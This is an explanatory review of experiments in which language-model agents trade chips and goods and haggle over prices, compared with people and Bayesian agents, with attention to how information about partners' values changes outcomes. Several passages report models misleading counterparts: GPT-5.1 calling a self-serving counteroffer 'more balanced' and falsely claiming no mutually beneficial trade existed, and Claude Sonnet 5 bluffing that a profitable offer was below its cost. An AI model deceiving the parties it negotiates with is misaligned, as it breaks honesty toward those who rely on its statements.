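| 10 green | 8 red | $2.20 | $2.60 | $0.20 |
| 9 green | 5 red | $0 | $3.00 | $1.50 |

When A swaps green chips for an equal number of B's red chips, A gains twice as much as B, because a red chip is worth 40 cents more than a green one to A but only 20 cents less to B. If a red chip were worth $0.45 to B, A would gain eight times as much as B. Neither player could tell how much the other gained, because each knows only its own values.

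An equal swap of green chips for red helps both sides only if one values red above $0.50 and the other values it below. C loses on every equal swap with A, although both could gain by trading ten green for eight red.

Qian and colleagues measured each group's total gain against the largest total that would leave no player worse off than at the start. In this example, moving all 30 red chips to A would add $9, but B would need 16 green chips to break even and C would need 22, and the game has only 30. The best feasible outcome adds $7 and leaves A with no green chips, C with six or seven red ones, and B and C with no gain. Green chips work like cash that can run out, so the total is highest when A pays as little as possible for each red chip. A group that realised 100% of the possible gains could therefore have divided them very unequally. The ten-for-ten swap with B realises $6 of the $7,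 or 86%, while swapping a single chip for another realises 9%.

### How the Bayesian agent chooses an offer

The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every combination of values that the other players might have. It assumes that they accept any trade that brings them a gain and refuse all others. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that at least one of the others would accept:

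$$\text{expected gain} = \Pr(\text{at least one player accepts}) \times g_A(x, y).$$

It then makes the offer with the highest result.

Suppose A is such an agent and considers all values between $0.10 and $1.00 equally likely. If A offers nine green chips for ten red, another player accepts if red is worth less than $0.45 to them. Each of the other two players has a 39% chance of accepting, so the chance that at least one accepts is 63%. A would gain $4.50 from the trade, so the expected gain is $2.82. Offering ten green chips would raise the probability to 69% but lower the gain to $4.00, for an expected gain of $2.77. Offering eight would give $2.78, so A offers nine.

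If both players refuse, A concludes that red is worth at least $0.45 to each of them. It discards lower values and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. Ignoring what A learns on the other players' turns, its best next offer is ten green for eight red. After one refused offer, a purely selfish agent therefore switches from asking for more chips than it gives to giving more than it asks for.

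If B accepts the first offer, A and C conclude that red is worth less than $0.45 to B. B and C also learn something about A, because they assume that A would only propose a trade that benefits it. However, the agent does not plan beyond the current trade, so it never holds back chips for a later turn or makes an offer just to learn from the answer.

### What each group earned

The table gives realised gains, averaged over the games of each version.

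| Traders | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, choosing from three ideas | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing from three ideas | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents earned the most in every version, although with two colours their lead over people and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. GPT-4o did about as well as people. With three and four colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly worse than people. Having a model write down three ideas and choose one made little difference.

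More colours make the search harder. With two colours, Qian and colleagues count about 37 opening offers that would benefit the proposer and might benefit someone else. There are 121 with three colours and 251 with four. The Bayesian agent evaluates every offer, which may be why its results held up while those of people and GPT-4o declined.

The Bayesian agents also had ideal partners, because each assumed that the others would accept any gain, however small, and the others were copies that did. A person might refuse a trade that earned them $1.50 and the proposer $4.50 if they suspected how uneven it was. The experiment therefore shows how well three Bayesian agents do together, but not how well one would do against people.

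### Equal swaps, concessions and refusals

Qian and colleagues also recorded the ratio of chips each proposer gave to chips it asked for. A ratio above 1 means the proposer gave more than it asked for. These are the averages for the three-colour game.

| Traders | Ratio, accepted offers | Ratio, refused offers | Proposer's gain, accepted offers | Proposer's gain if refused offers had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
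| People | 1.04 | 0.84 | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.92 | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | 1.08 | $0.33 | $0.53 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.94 | 0.78 | $3.17 | $3.39 |

They plotted the accepted and refused offers but did not give an overall acceptance rate for each group. The Bayesian agents declined the most offers, while few of the language models' offers were refused. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), other players accepted about half of the offers that people made without AI help.

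People's offers clustered around one chip for one chip. The median accepted offer had a ratio of exactly 1 in all three versions, and so did the median refused offer in the versions with three and four colours. An equal ratio therefore did not guarantee acceptance, as expected, since the other player's gain depends on values that the proposer can't see.

Qian and colleagues describe the Bayesian agents as aggressive, but the agents' accepted offers had almost the same ratio as people's (0.94 compared with 1.04). Bayesian proposers still gained more than two and a half times as much per trade as human proposers, probably mostly because they traded more chips at a time and chose the colours better, and less because they bargained hard over the ratio.

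GPT-4o was much more generous. In all three versions, it gave about 1.7 chips for each chip it received in accepted trades, and the language models sometimes offered as many as five for one. Its proposers gained only about a third as much per accepted trade as people did in the three-colour game, but its groups earned about the same total. So either the players who accepted these offers gained more, or the models completed more trades. Each player proposes three times and answers six times, so a generous proposer recovers what it gives away when the others are just as generous. It would probably do poorly against a Bayesian agent.

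Qian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the concessions. The models may have learned to avoid friction from cooperative dialogues in their training data. They may produce cautious answers because nobody trained them on the results of their trades. Or they may favour equal outcomes and make generous offers to secure a deal. Qian and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

A simpler possibility is that the models were trying to trade chips of equal value, judged by their own private values. In the example above, A would offer nine green chips for five red ones, since both sides of the trade are worth $4.50 to A. The ratio is 1.8, A gains nothing, and B and C would both gladly accept. This is close to GPT-4o's pattern of high ratios, tiny gains and few refusals. Such an offer can also reduce the total gain. If B and C both accept and the random draw picks C, the trade produces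 $1.50 instead of the $3.00 it would have produced with B.

Some of the apparent generosity was error. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on the offers that others accepted, even though it was instructed not to propose losing trades. It could have been generous without losing money, by giving its partners most of the gains from trade.

### Why people may prefer one for one

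Fairness is one explanation for why people swap equal numbers of chips, since this is the only kind of equality everyone in the game can check. A proposer who offered five chips for eight to equalise the gains could not prove that the trade would do so, and without messages could not even claim it.

Qian and colleagues favour this explanation and report that fairness and cooperation came up consistently in the survey after the games. But their tally of the strategies people described is less clear, with 112 answers about making a profit, 56 about collaborating and 55 about collecting particular colours. The average rating was between 5.3 and 5.8, near the middle of a scale from 1 (highly competitive) to 10 (highly collaborative).

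A selfish player could also arrive at one for one. Red, blue and purple chips each have an average private value of $0.55, close to the $0.50 that a green chip is worth. A player who knows nothing about the others should therefore expect a typical stranger to be nearly indifferent to an equal swap. About half of all strangers would gain from it, and with two potential partners the chance that at least one would gain is between 69% and 80%, depending on the colours. That is why the Bayesian agent's best opening offer in the example was nine for ten, nearly an equal swap. An experiment would have to vary what players know about each other's values to separate this reasoning from a concern for fairness, and this one did not.

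Players who insist on swapping equal numbers of chips can miss trades that would benefit both sides. If values are spread evenly over the range, all three players in the two-colour game value red above $0.50, or all three value it below, in about 26% of games. No equal swap can benefit both sides in those games, although trades at other ratios could. The problem is smaller with more colours, because players can also swap red for blue or blue for purple.

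A preference for small trades also reduces people's gains, and it is easy to confuse with a preference for equal trades. Zhu and colleagues attribute people's modest results to both cautious trading and the fairness norm. Because people had only three chances to propose, caution alone could explain much of the shortfall.

### Forced regret

An early trade can use up chips that a player needs for a better trade later. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret. In one of their games, the third player accepted an offer on the first turn and ended up with chips worth $10.80. On the next turn, the second player made a better offer, but the third player no longer had the right chips to accept it. Without the first trade, the third player could have ended up with chips worth $11.00. Unforced regret is when a player could have made the better choice at the time, for example by accepting a profitable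 offer that it declined.

The same thing can happen to B in the example. Suppose B accepts nine green chips from A for all ten of its red ones and gains $1.50. C then offers ten green for nine red, which would have gained B $2.30, but B has no red chips left. B has missed out on 80 cents by accepting too early. The group has still done better, because the trade with A produced $6.00 in total and the trade with C would have produced only $2.70. Forced regret measures what one player missed, so it is a poor guide to whether the group traded efficiently.

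People and language models made more regrettable proposals and acceptances than the Bayesian agents. The differences in forced regret were fairly small, with slightly more among the language models. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of limited foresight. But the Bayesian agents don't look ahead either. They accept anything that brings an immediate gain, so foresight cannot explain why they did better.

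Regret is also measured in hindsight. When B accepted A's offer, it could not know that C would offer more, and a player that waits may get nothing better. A fairer test would compare each acceptance with what the player could reasonably have expected from waiting. Agents that receive many generous offers will have more forced regrets because more good offers arrive after they have traded. This may account for part of the language models' slightly higher count.

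### Later models in the same game

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, so by late 2026 these results describe old models. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which behaved in almost the opposite way. About 90% of their offers were to trade one chip for one chip. They rarely proposed trades that would lose them money or earn them much, and their groups earned less than people or GPT-4o. Asking them to consider several ideas first barely changed this.

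Zhu and colleagues got much better results from Gemini 2.5 Flash by rewriting the prompt. The new prompt stated that the model had only three chances to propose, discouraged very conservative trades such as one chip for one chip, and included sample offers involving four or more chips. In the four-colour game, groups of these agents realised 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Flash. The model's habit of trading single chips could therefore be changed, and a few lines of instruction may have been enough to do it.

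Zhu and colleagues call this performance superhuman, which overstates the result. The lead over people is about six percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points on each average. The Bayesian agents in the earlier study realised 73%.

Next, 243 people played in groups of three and could, on each turn, use the model's help or act on their own. In one game the model was an adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third a delegate that made the move itself. Groups realised about 62% of the possible gains with access to the delegate, 56% with the coach and 54% with the adviser. The delegate's advantage over people without AI was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$), but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help ($p = 0.10$).

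The delegates proposed larger and less equal trades than people did. Other players accepted 46% of the delegates' offers and 51% of the offers that people made themselves in the same games, a difference that could be due to chance. But players usually gained more from accepting a delegate's offer than from accepting a person's. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to benefit from its presence. They gained 21.8% of their group's possible total on average, compared with 17.9% for players in groups without AI, although this difference was not quite significant either. Larger trades at unequal ratios can therefore be better for the other side than the equal swaps that people tend to propose.

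People still preferred to stay in control. When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44% picked the adviser and only 19% picked the delegate. They also changed about 30% of the adviser's suggested offers before sending them. Zhu and colleagues think these changes filtered out some of the most valuable trades.

Prompts can also make models trade more like people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the human records from the chip game to write profiles of how individual participants behaved, and gave these profiles to models that simulated new games. The simulated results were closer to those of new human players when the profile contained one well-chosen trait than when the models had no profile. Profiles that listed every trait had no clear advantage over those with one.

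## What agents offer when they know the other side's values

In the chip game, players could not see what a chip was worth to anyone else, so they might have swapped one for one out of fairness or because they lacked this information. Erdogan and colleagues used a game in which two agents hold goods X and Y and can both see who holds what. They varied only what each agent was told about values. At the lowest level, an agent is told only its own values. At the middle level, it is also told which good the other side values more. At the highest level, it is also told the other side's exact value for each unit.

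They tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 from xAI. Each model traded with a copy of itself in 90 markets at each level. Agent A sends the first message, and the two agents alternate for at most eight messages, each making at most three proposals. The last message can only answer an offer. As in the original exchange game, the agents make at most one exchange.

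The prompt instructs each agent to pursue only its own gain, not to treat equal quantities, equal gains or a full exchange as objectives, and not to stop at the first offer that helps both sides. An equal swap is therefore more likely to be a guess about what the other side will accept than an attempt to be fair.

An agent that knows only how its partner ranks the goods can be sure that the partner gains from an equal swap, but not from an unequal one. In a market with two goods, the ranking is enough to find the trade with the largest total value, but the agent needs exact values to work out the worst terms its partner would accept.

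### Markets where one side gains by trading less

Each agent holds two to six units of one good and one unit of the other. Its partner holds the reverse, and each prefers the good its partner has more of. An agent's two values always add up to 100, so values of 5 and 95 give it a strong preference for one good, while values of 45 and 55 give it almost none.

Let $l_A$ and $l_B$ be the value that each agent puts on a unit of its own plentiful good. If A gives $x$ units of X and B gives $y$ units of Y, the gains are

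$$g_A = (100 - l_A)\,y - l_A\,x, \qquad g_B = (100 - l_B)\,x - l_B\,y,$$

$$g_A + g_B = (100 - l_A - l_B)(x + y).$$

Each unit traded adds the same amount to the total, whichever good it is. As long as neither agent gives away its single unit of the good it prefers, realised gains equal the share of the plentiful units that changed hands. A score of 75% means a quarter of those units stayed with their original owners.

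The table shows some trades in a market where each agent has four plentiful units. Agent A values X at 5 and Y at 95, and agent B values X at 55 and Y at 45.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Realised gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X | 1 Y | 90 | 10 | 100 | 25% |
| 4 X | 4 Y | 360 | 40 | 400 | 100% |
| 4 X | 3 Y | 265 | 85 | 350 | 87.5% |
| 4 X | 2 Y | 170 | 130 | 300 | 75% |
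| 4 X | 1 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 62.5% |

B can do much better than the full exchange by holding back some of its Y, because A values Y so highly that it still gains from a poor rate. A can't do the same with X, because B would lose 15 if A offered only three X for four Y.

Erdogan and colleagues call this an extraction opportunity. For each agent, they found the best trade that lowers the total but still leaves the partner with some gain, and compared it with the full exchange. The agent that could improve its own result more has the greater opportunity. In these markets that is always the agent with the milder preference, because the units it keeps are worth more to it and its partner will accept a worse rate. They built 30 markets in which A has the greater opportunity, 30 in which B does, and 30 in which their opportunities are equal.

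Under this construction, a greedy B and a B that wanted equal gains could make the same counteroffer. In the example, the full exchange gives A nine times as much as B. When B asks for four X and offers three Y, the counteroffer is extractive, but it also makes the gains more equal and raises the Nash product. B ends up ahead of A only near the bottom of the table.

### One market at three levels of information

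Erdogan and colleagues print three example conversations between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, A and B, in the same market, where each agent has two units of its plentiful good. When the agents know only their own values, they swap one X for one Y and realise 50% of the possible gains. When they also know how the other ranks the goods, they swap two X for two Y and realise all of the gains. When they know each other's exact values, A gives one X for two Y, and the realised gains fall to 75% because A keeps a unit of X that B values more.

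The example is a little misleading, because it shows a model doing worse with exact values that did better with them on average. It does show that agents can fail in two ways: they may never think of the best trade, or they may think of it and then agree on something else. Two measures separate these failures. Candidate quality, $Q$, is the score of the best offer that anyone made during the conversation, counting only offers that would leave neither side worse off than with no deal. Realised gains, $W$, are the score of the final outcome, which is zero if the agents do not agree. The realisation gap is the difference,

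$$L = Q - W.$$

Suppose that in the market with four plentiful units each, A offers four for four, B counters by asking for four X in return for two Y, and A accepts. Then $Q$ is 100%, $W$ is 75% and $L$ is 25 percentage points. If neither agent had suggested more than swapping one unit for one unit, and they agreed on that, $Q$ and $W$ would both be 25%, with no gap. A small gap can therefore mean either that the agents agreed on the best offer made or that none of the offers was worth much.

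### Which models did better with exact values

| Model | Realised gains with a ranking | Realised gains with exact values | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | +13.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | +10.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, and Grok 4.3 did better. All three results were consistent across the three groups of markets. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with exact values only where the two agents had equal opportunities.

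Stronger models tend to be among those that did worse. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI sells Sol as a mid-priced model and Luna as a much cheaper one. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did worse, while Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 did better. No simple rule about newer models fits these results, because GPT-5.1 is a year old and behaved like Sol. The ten models did not include OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

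A ceiling effect explains part of the split. When they had a ranking rather than exact values, Sol and GPT-5.1 already moved nearly every unit that ought to move, so they had little room to improve. Luna and Sonnet 5 missed about 30% of the possible gains, either because they traded too little or because they failed to agree. With exact values, Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 made better offers and ended up with better trades. The ceiling effect explains why Sol did not improve, but not why it fell by seven points.

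The researchers requested low reasoning effort for every model, so some of the weaker results might improve with more reasoning. Their margins of error cover only the variation between markets, not how much a model's behaviour would vary if it played the same market again.

### Extractive counteroffers and who paid for them

Sol bargained harder when it knew the other side's exact values. In the markets where B had the greater opportunity, Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.63 to 1.13.

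The gains moved the same way. With Sol on both sides, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the largest possible total, and A's fell by 22.5. The combined gain fell by about 11 points because B could only improve its terms by keeping units that A valued more. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern, and when A had the greater opportunity, A gained at B's expense.

Erdogan and colleagues associate full disclosure with less equal gains, but Sol's average gains in these markets seem to have become more equal. Their table of values implies that a full exchange gives A about 77% of the total and B about 23%, averaged over the 30 markets. If Sol's agents came close to a full exchange when they had only a ranking, as its overall score suggests, exact values lowered A's average share to about 54% and raised B's to about 34%. In markets where a full exchange is nearly even, the same counteroffers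 could easily have put B ahead, so outcomes in some markets may have become less equal.

The 30 markets with equal opportunities are better evidence that these agents were not trying to be fair. Both agents in these markets have the same strength of preference, so a full exchange gives them equal gains and any extractive counteroffer makes the gains unequal. An agent that wanted equal gains would have had no reason to move away from the full exchange, yet Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 still realised less with exact values than with a ranking. However, the prompt told these agents to get as much as they could, and the experiment did not test a neutral prompt, so it shows only what they do with exact values when told to be selfish.

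More extractive counteroffers did not always come with a lower total. Luna made more of them with exact values in every group of markets, and its total still rose. Sonnet 5 made them at both levels and also did better with exact values. This is possible because the definition compares a counteroffer with the offer just before it, not with the trade the agents would otherwise have made. Suppose that with a ranking, two agents in the market from the earlier table trade one X for one Y and realise 25%. With exact values, A offers four for four, B counters with four X for two Y, and A accepts. B's counteroffer is extractive, but the trade realises 75%. An extractive counteroffer that the other side rejects may also do no harm, if the agents have enough messages left to agree on a better trade.

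Knowing both sides' exact values can also help an agent challenge misleading claims. In one conversation between two copies of GPT-5.1, an agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent knew both sides' values and objected, and they settled on a more even trade. An agent that knew only its own values could not have checked the claim. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 told Gemini that no trade could help both sides. Gemini disputed this, and they agreed on a trade with the largest possible total gain.

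Some models can't use knowledge of their partner to get better terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3 negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible contract and 1 the best, and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood what the other side wanted, but the sellers gave it to them and asked for little in return. Sol and Opus 5.5, by contrast, used the information to push for better terms. The two experiments differ in their models, prompts and rules, so it is hard to say which matters most, but the instruction to look systematically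 for the most profitable acceptable bundle probably made some difference.

### More goods, longer conversations and a mediator

Exact values helped more consistently when there were ten goods. Erdogan and colleagues took six two-good markets in which B had the greater opportunity and expanded them to six and then ten goods. They ran each market twice, swapping the names of the goods between runs. At ten goods, exact values improved the best offer for all ten models and realised gains for nine, while Sol's gains barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had lost almost nine points in the main experiment, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

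An agent learns much less from a ranking in these markets. With two goods and opposite preferences, it is obvious which agent should get each good. But if a good is third on A's list and fifth on B's, either of them may value it more. With six goods, the agents could still reach the maximum by exchanging everything they had plenty of. With ten, that rule would have achieved only 43% to 72% of it, because some goods were already with the agent that valued them more. The larger markets also offered different opportunities for extraction, so the difficulty of the search may not explain the whole change.

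Longer conversations can partly make up for missing information. In six markets with two goods, the researchers extended the conversation from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's realised gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 when they knew each other's exact values. All of the ten models except Sol and Grok 4.7 improved more with the least information. The agents may have learned each other's preferences by asking, as the prompt encouraged them to do, but trying out more offers may have helped as much. With two messages, A makes one offer and B can only accept or reject it, while with twelve each agent can make up to five offers.

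A mediator that was given exact values came close to the largest possible total. When the same models negotiated directly, they did better with a ranking than with exact values. The mediator was a third copy of the model. It proposed a trade intended to maximise the total, and each trader privately accepted or refused it. The researchers tried this with four models in the 30 markets where B had the greater opportunity.

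The mediator's objective may not explain this result, because its prompt and the rules changed at the same time. Traders in the mediated version could not make counteroffers, so B could not ask for better terms and had every reason to accept a small gain. When the mediator had only a ranking or less, direct negotiation produced higher totals, since the traders could try several offers.

### Trades between different models

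Most of these results come from models that traded with copies of themselves. Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in the original 90 markets. The table shows the percentage-point change in realised gains when the agents had exact values instead of a ranking.

| Pair | A has the greater opportunity | B has the greater opportunity | Equal opportunities |
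|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −9.6 | −9.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −5.7 | −0.9 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.0 | −2.0 | +6.1 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.8 | −1.1 | +7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +4.9 | −0.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +10.8 | +18.9 | +23.8 |

The effects mostly follow from how each model behaved when trading with a copy of itself. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 each improved with exact values in that setting, and they also improved when trading with each other, mainly by making better offers. The three pairs that lost five points or more in some group, or came closest to doing so, all include GPT-5.1 or Gemini. In every pair, exact values helped most where neither side had more opportunity to extract than the other.

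These figures average over both ways of assigning the models to A and B. They measure the pair's combined gain, so they cannot show whether GPT-5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 when the two were paired, or whether a stronger model takes advantage of a weaker one.

### When one side makes the last offer

In barter, agents settle both how much they trade and how they share the gains. Erdogan and colleagues studied only the sharing, using a game where a seller and a buyer haggle over one item. Any agreed price produces the same total gain, so outcomes differ only in how the agents divide it and whether they reach a deal. The researchers scored each outcome from 0 to 1 by its Nash product. At the middle level of information, they told the agents only that some price would benefit both.

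Agents that knew the other side's exact values often reached more agreements, but on less equal terms. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70% of negotiations at the middle level and 93.3% with exact values, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70-to-30 split would earn 0.84, and a 94-to-6 split about 0.23. With six messages, Grok 4.7 went from 80% agreement to 100%, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Its candidate quality rose to 0.97, so its agents had proposed nearly equal splits before settling on less equal ones.

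The agent that makes the first offer usually benefits. With two messages and exact values, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one. These figures cover only completed deals, but they show that GPT-5.1 accepted offers that gave it almost nothing when the alternative was nothing. Most people in the ultimatum game would have refused such offers. The prompt said that there was no reward for fairness, and GPT-5.1 behaved like the selfish responder described in textbooks.

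With exact values, most models' agents shared the gains more evenly when they had six messages than when they had two. Claude Opus 5.5's average score among agreements rose from 0.24 to 0.92, and Luna's from 0.02 to 0.83. More messages should not have this effect if both sides are selfish and look ahead. The message limit is always even and the last message can only accept or refuse, so the agent that starts also makes the last offer and could wait until then to ask for nearly everything. Either the agents did not see the advantage of waiting or they preferred to settle early.

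GPT-5.1 seems to have partly understood it. With exact values, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a last offer, compared with 5 of 30 at the middle level. In 13 of those 17, the agent asked for more in its last offer than it had before. These cases are not a random sample, because information also affects which negotiations last that long, but a selfish agent that saw the deadline coming would act the same way.

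*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) removed the advantage of making the last offer. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, for up to six rounds, and trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When both sides knew both values, all five models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, split the gains almost equally, with buyers getting 50% to 56%. So agents that know the exact values do not always reach lopsided deals, and the rules of the game may matter as much as the information.

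When only one side knew both values, the uninformed side did better. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gains and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side made concessions towards it. Erdogan and colleagues found something similar in two-message negotiations that the buyer started. The seller could not make an offer, so it had little use for knowing what the buyer would accept. Giving exact values to the seller alone left its gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models.

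People react to this kind of information in nearly the opposite way. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews an experiment in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets, one playing for a prize of $1.25 and the other for $3.75. When each knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50. Nobody had told these players to ignore fairness, so the contrast may come from the instructions as much as from the players. The samples were also small, with 11 pairs who knew both prizes and 8 who knew only their own.

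In a separate auction game, Erdogan and colleagues found that realised gains fell for nine of ten models when agents knew the exact values. Sellers asked for more and buyers bid less, which blocked profitable trades.

### Accepting losses and refusing gains

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a price at which it would lose money. This happened in 8 of 90 price negotiations when the agents knew only their own values and in 5 of 90 at the middle level of information, but never when they knew the other side's exact values. The program blocked all 13 trades. In one of them, a buyer that valued the item at 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55, even though it worked out in its private explanation that it would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should refuse.

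In 11 of the 13 cases, the model accepted the offer and then wrote an explanation that recommended refusing it. The reply format may be partly responsible, because it puts the decision before the reasoning. A model that does the arithmetic only while writing its explanation has already given its answer. If so, these acceptances result more from how the program collected the replies than from generosity or a wish to agree.

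Weaker models make such mistakes more often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the quantity and payment in a supply contract. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. A weak model's acceptance rate may therefore include a fair number of deals that it should have refused out of self-interest alone.

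Sonnet 5 also refused a deal that would have paid it well. As a seller with a cost of 22.4, it told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, while noting in its private explanation that 25 would bring a profit. The buyer raised its offer to 26, which would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. Sonnet 5 said that this was still below its cost and refused on the last message, so both got nothing. It was turning down 86% of the gains, so its refusal doesn't suggest that it objected to an unfair share, as a refusal on the last message normally would. It may have been keeping up its bluff.

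## Red and blue chips needed to cross a board

Colored Trails is a board game for studying how people and programs exchange resources. Each player has a set of coloured chips and moves a piece across a board of coloured squares. A player must give up one chip of the same colour to enter a square, so a player that lacks a colour has to get it from somebody else or find a way round. An agent that makes no deal may be stuck near the start while its partner reaches the goal, whereas in the exchange game it would just keep its goods.

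*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) reported the first experiments, in which students played in groups of four and could break their agreements. On one board, one player had every chip it needed, and the other three each needed a chip that only this player could supply. Among people in the self-sufficient role, 81% both gave and received chips, and 11% did not trade. Other students wrote programs to play the game, and 81% of the programs in that role exchanged nothing. The programs were closer to what game theory recommends for a selfish player, but they averaged 70 points on this board, compared with about 142 for people. However, only 11 programs worked well enough to take part.

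People also refuse some one-sided offers in Colored Trails, as they do in the ultimatum game. *Colored Trails* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2005) describes a small test with a single offer per game. One program proposed whichever exchange was best for itself without leaving the other player worse off, and people declined 8 of its 21 offers. A second program had learned from earlier games how people weigh their own gain against fairness and the players' combined gain. People declined 5 of its 21 offers, and it earned 37% more than the first. The format may explain some of the goodwill between human players. *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) found that people were more helpful on the board than when they chose from a table of the same payoffs.

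### Three kinds of board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game for language models as CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom right corner. Those two corners are green. Half of the other squares are red and half are blue. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

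On an independent board, each player can cross with its own chips. On a mutually dependent board, each player needs exactly two chips from the other to cross. On an asymmetric board, Red can cross alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. Wyse and colleagues used 20 independent boards, 20 mutually dependent ones and 40 asymmetric ones.

The prompt shows each agent the board, both players' chips and a best route for each player, so both agents can work out who needs the other's chips. It also describes the agent as selfish and instructs it to cooperate only if it will strictly benefit.

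The six models all date from 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model played against a copy of itself once per board, except GPT-4.1, which played five games per board in the main version.

### What a red chip is worth to each side

The shortest crossing takes six moves. A player that makes it without trading keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 20 + 50 = 70. On a board this small, any player that can cross on its own colour can do so in six moves, so on an asymmetric board Red's outside option is 70 and Blue's is 0.

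Suppose Blue gives $b$ blue chips for $r$ red ones, and both players then cross in six moves. Their scores are

$$s_R = 70 + 5(b - r), \qquad s_B = 70 - 5(b - r), \qquad s_R + s_B = 140.$$

A leftover chip of either colour is worth 5 points to either player, so the exchange ratio only shifts points between them. All the gains from trade come from getting Blue across, which adds 70 points. The table shows how the players divide those points when Blue needs one red chip.

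| Blue chips given for one red chip | Red's score | Blue's score | Red's gain | Blue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 75 | 65 | 5 | 65 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 8 | 105 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 115 | 25 | 45 | 25 |

The one-for-one swap gives Blue the whole gain and Red none, although it looks fair because each side hands over one chip and both finish on 70. For both to gain equally, Blue would have to give Red eight chips for one. If Red wanted at least the 27% share that the average person demands in the ultimatum game, it would accept no fewer than five.

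Wyse and colleagues measure inequality by the Gini coefficient of the final scores, which is zero for the one-for-one swap. They also count how often both players end up better off than with no interaction. The one-for-one swap doesn't count, because Red still scores 70. The smallest trade that benefits both players is two-for-one.

Mutually dependent boards are much simpler. Both players score zero without a trade, and swapping two chips for two raises both to 70, so neither has a stronger claim to better terms.

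### Results with ordinary swaps

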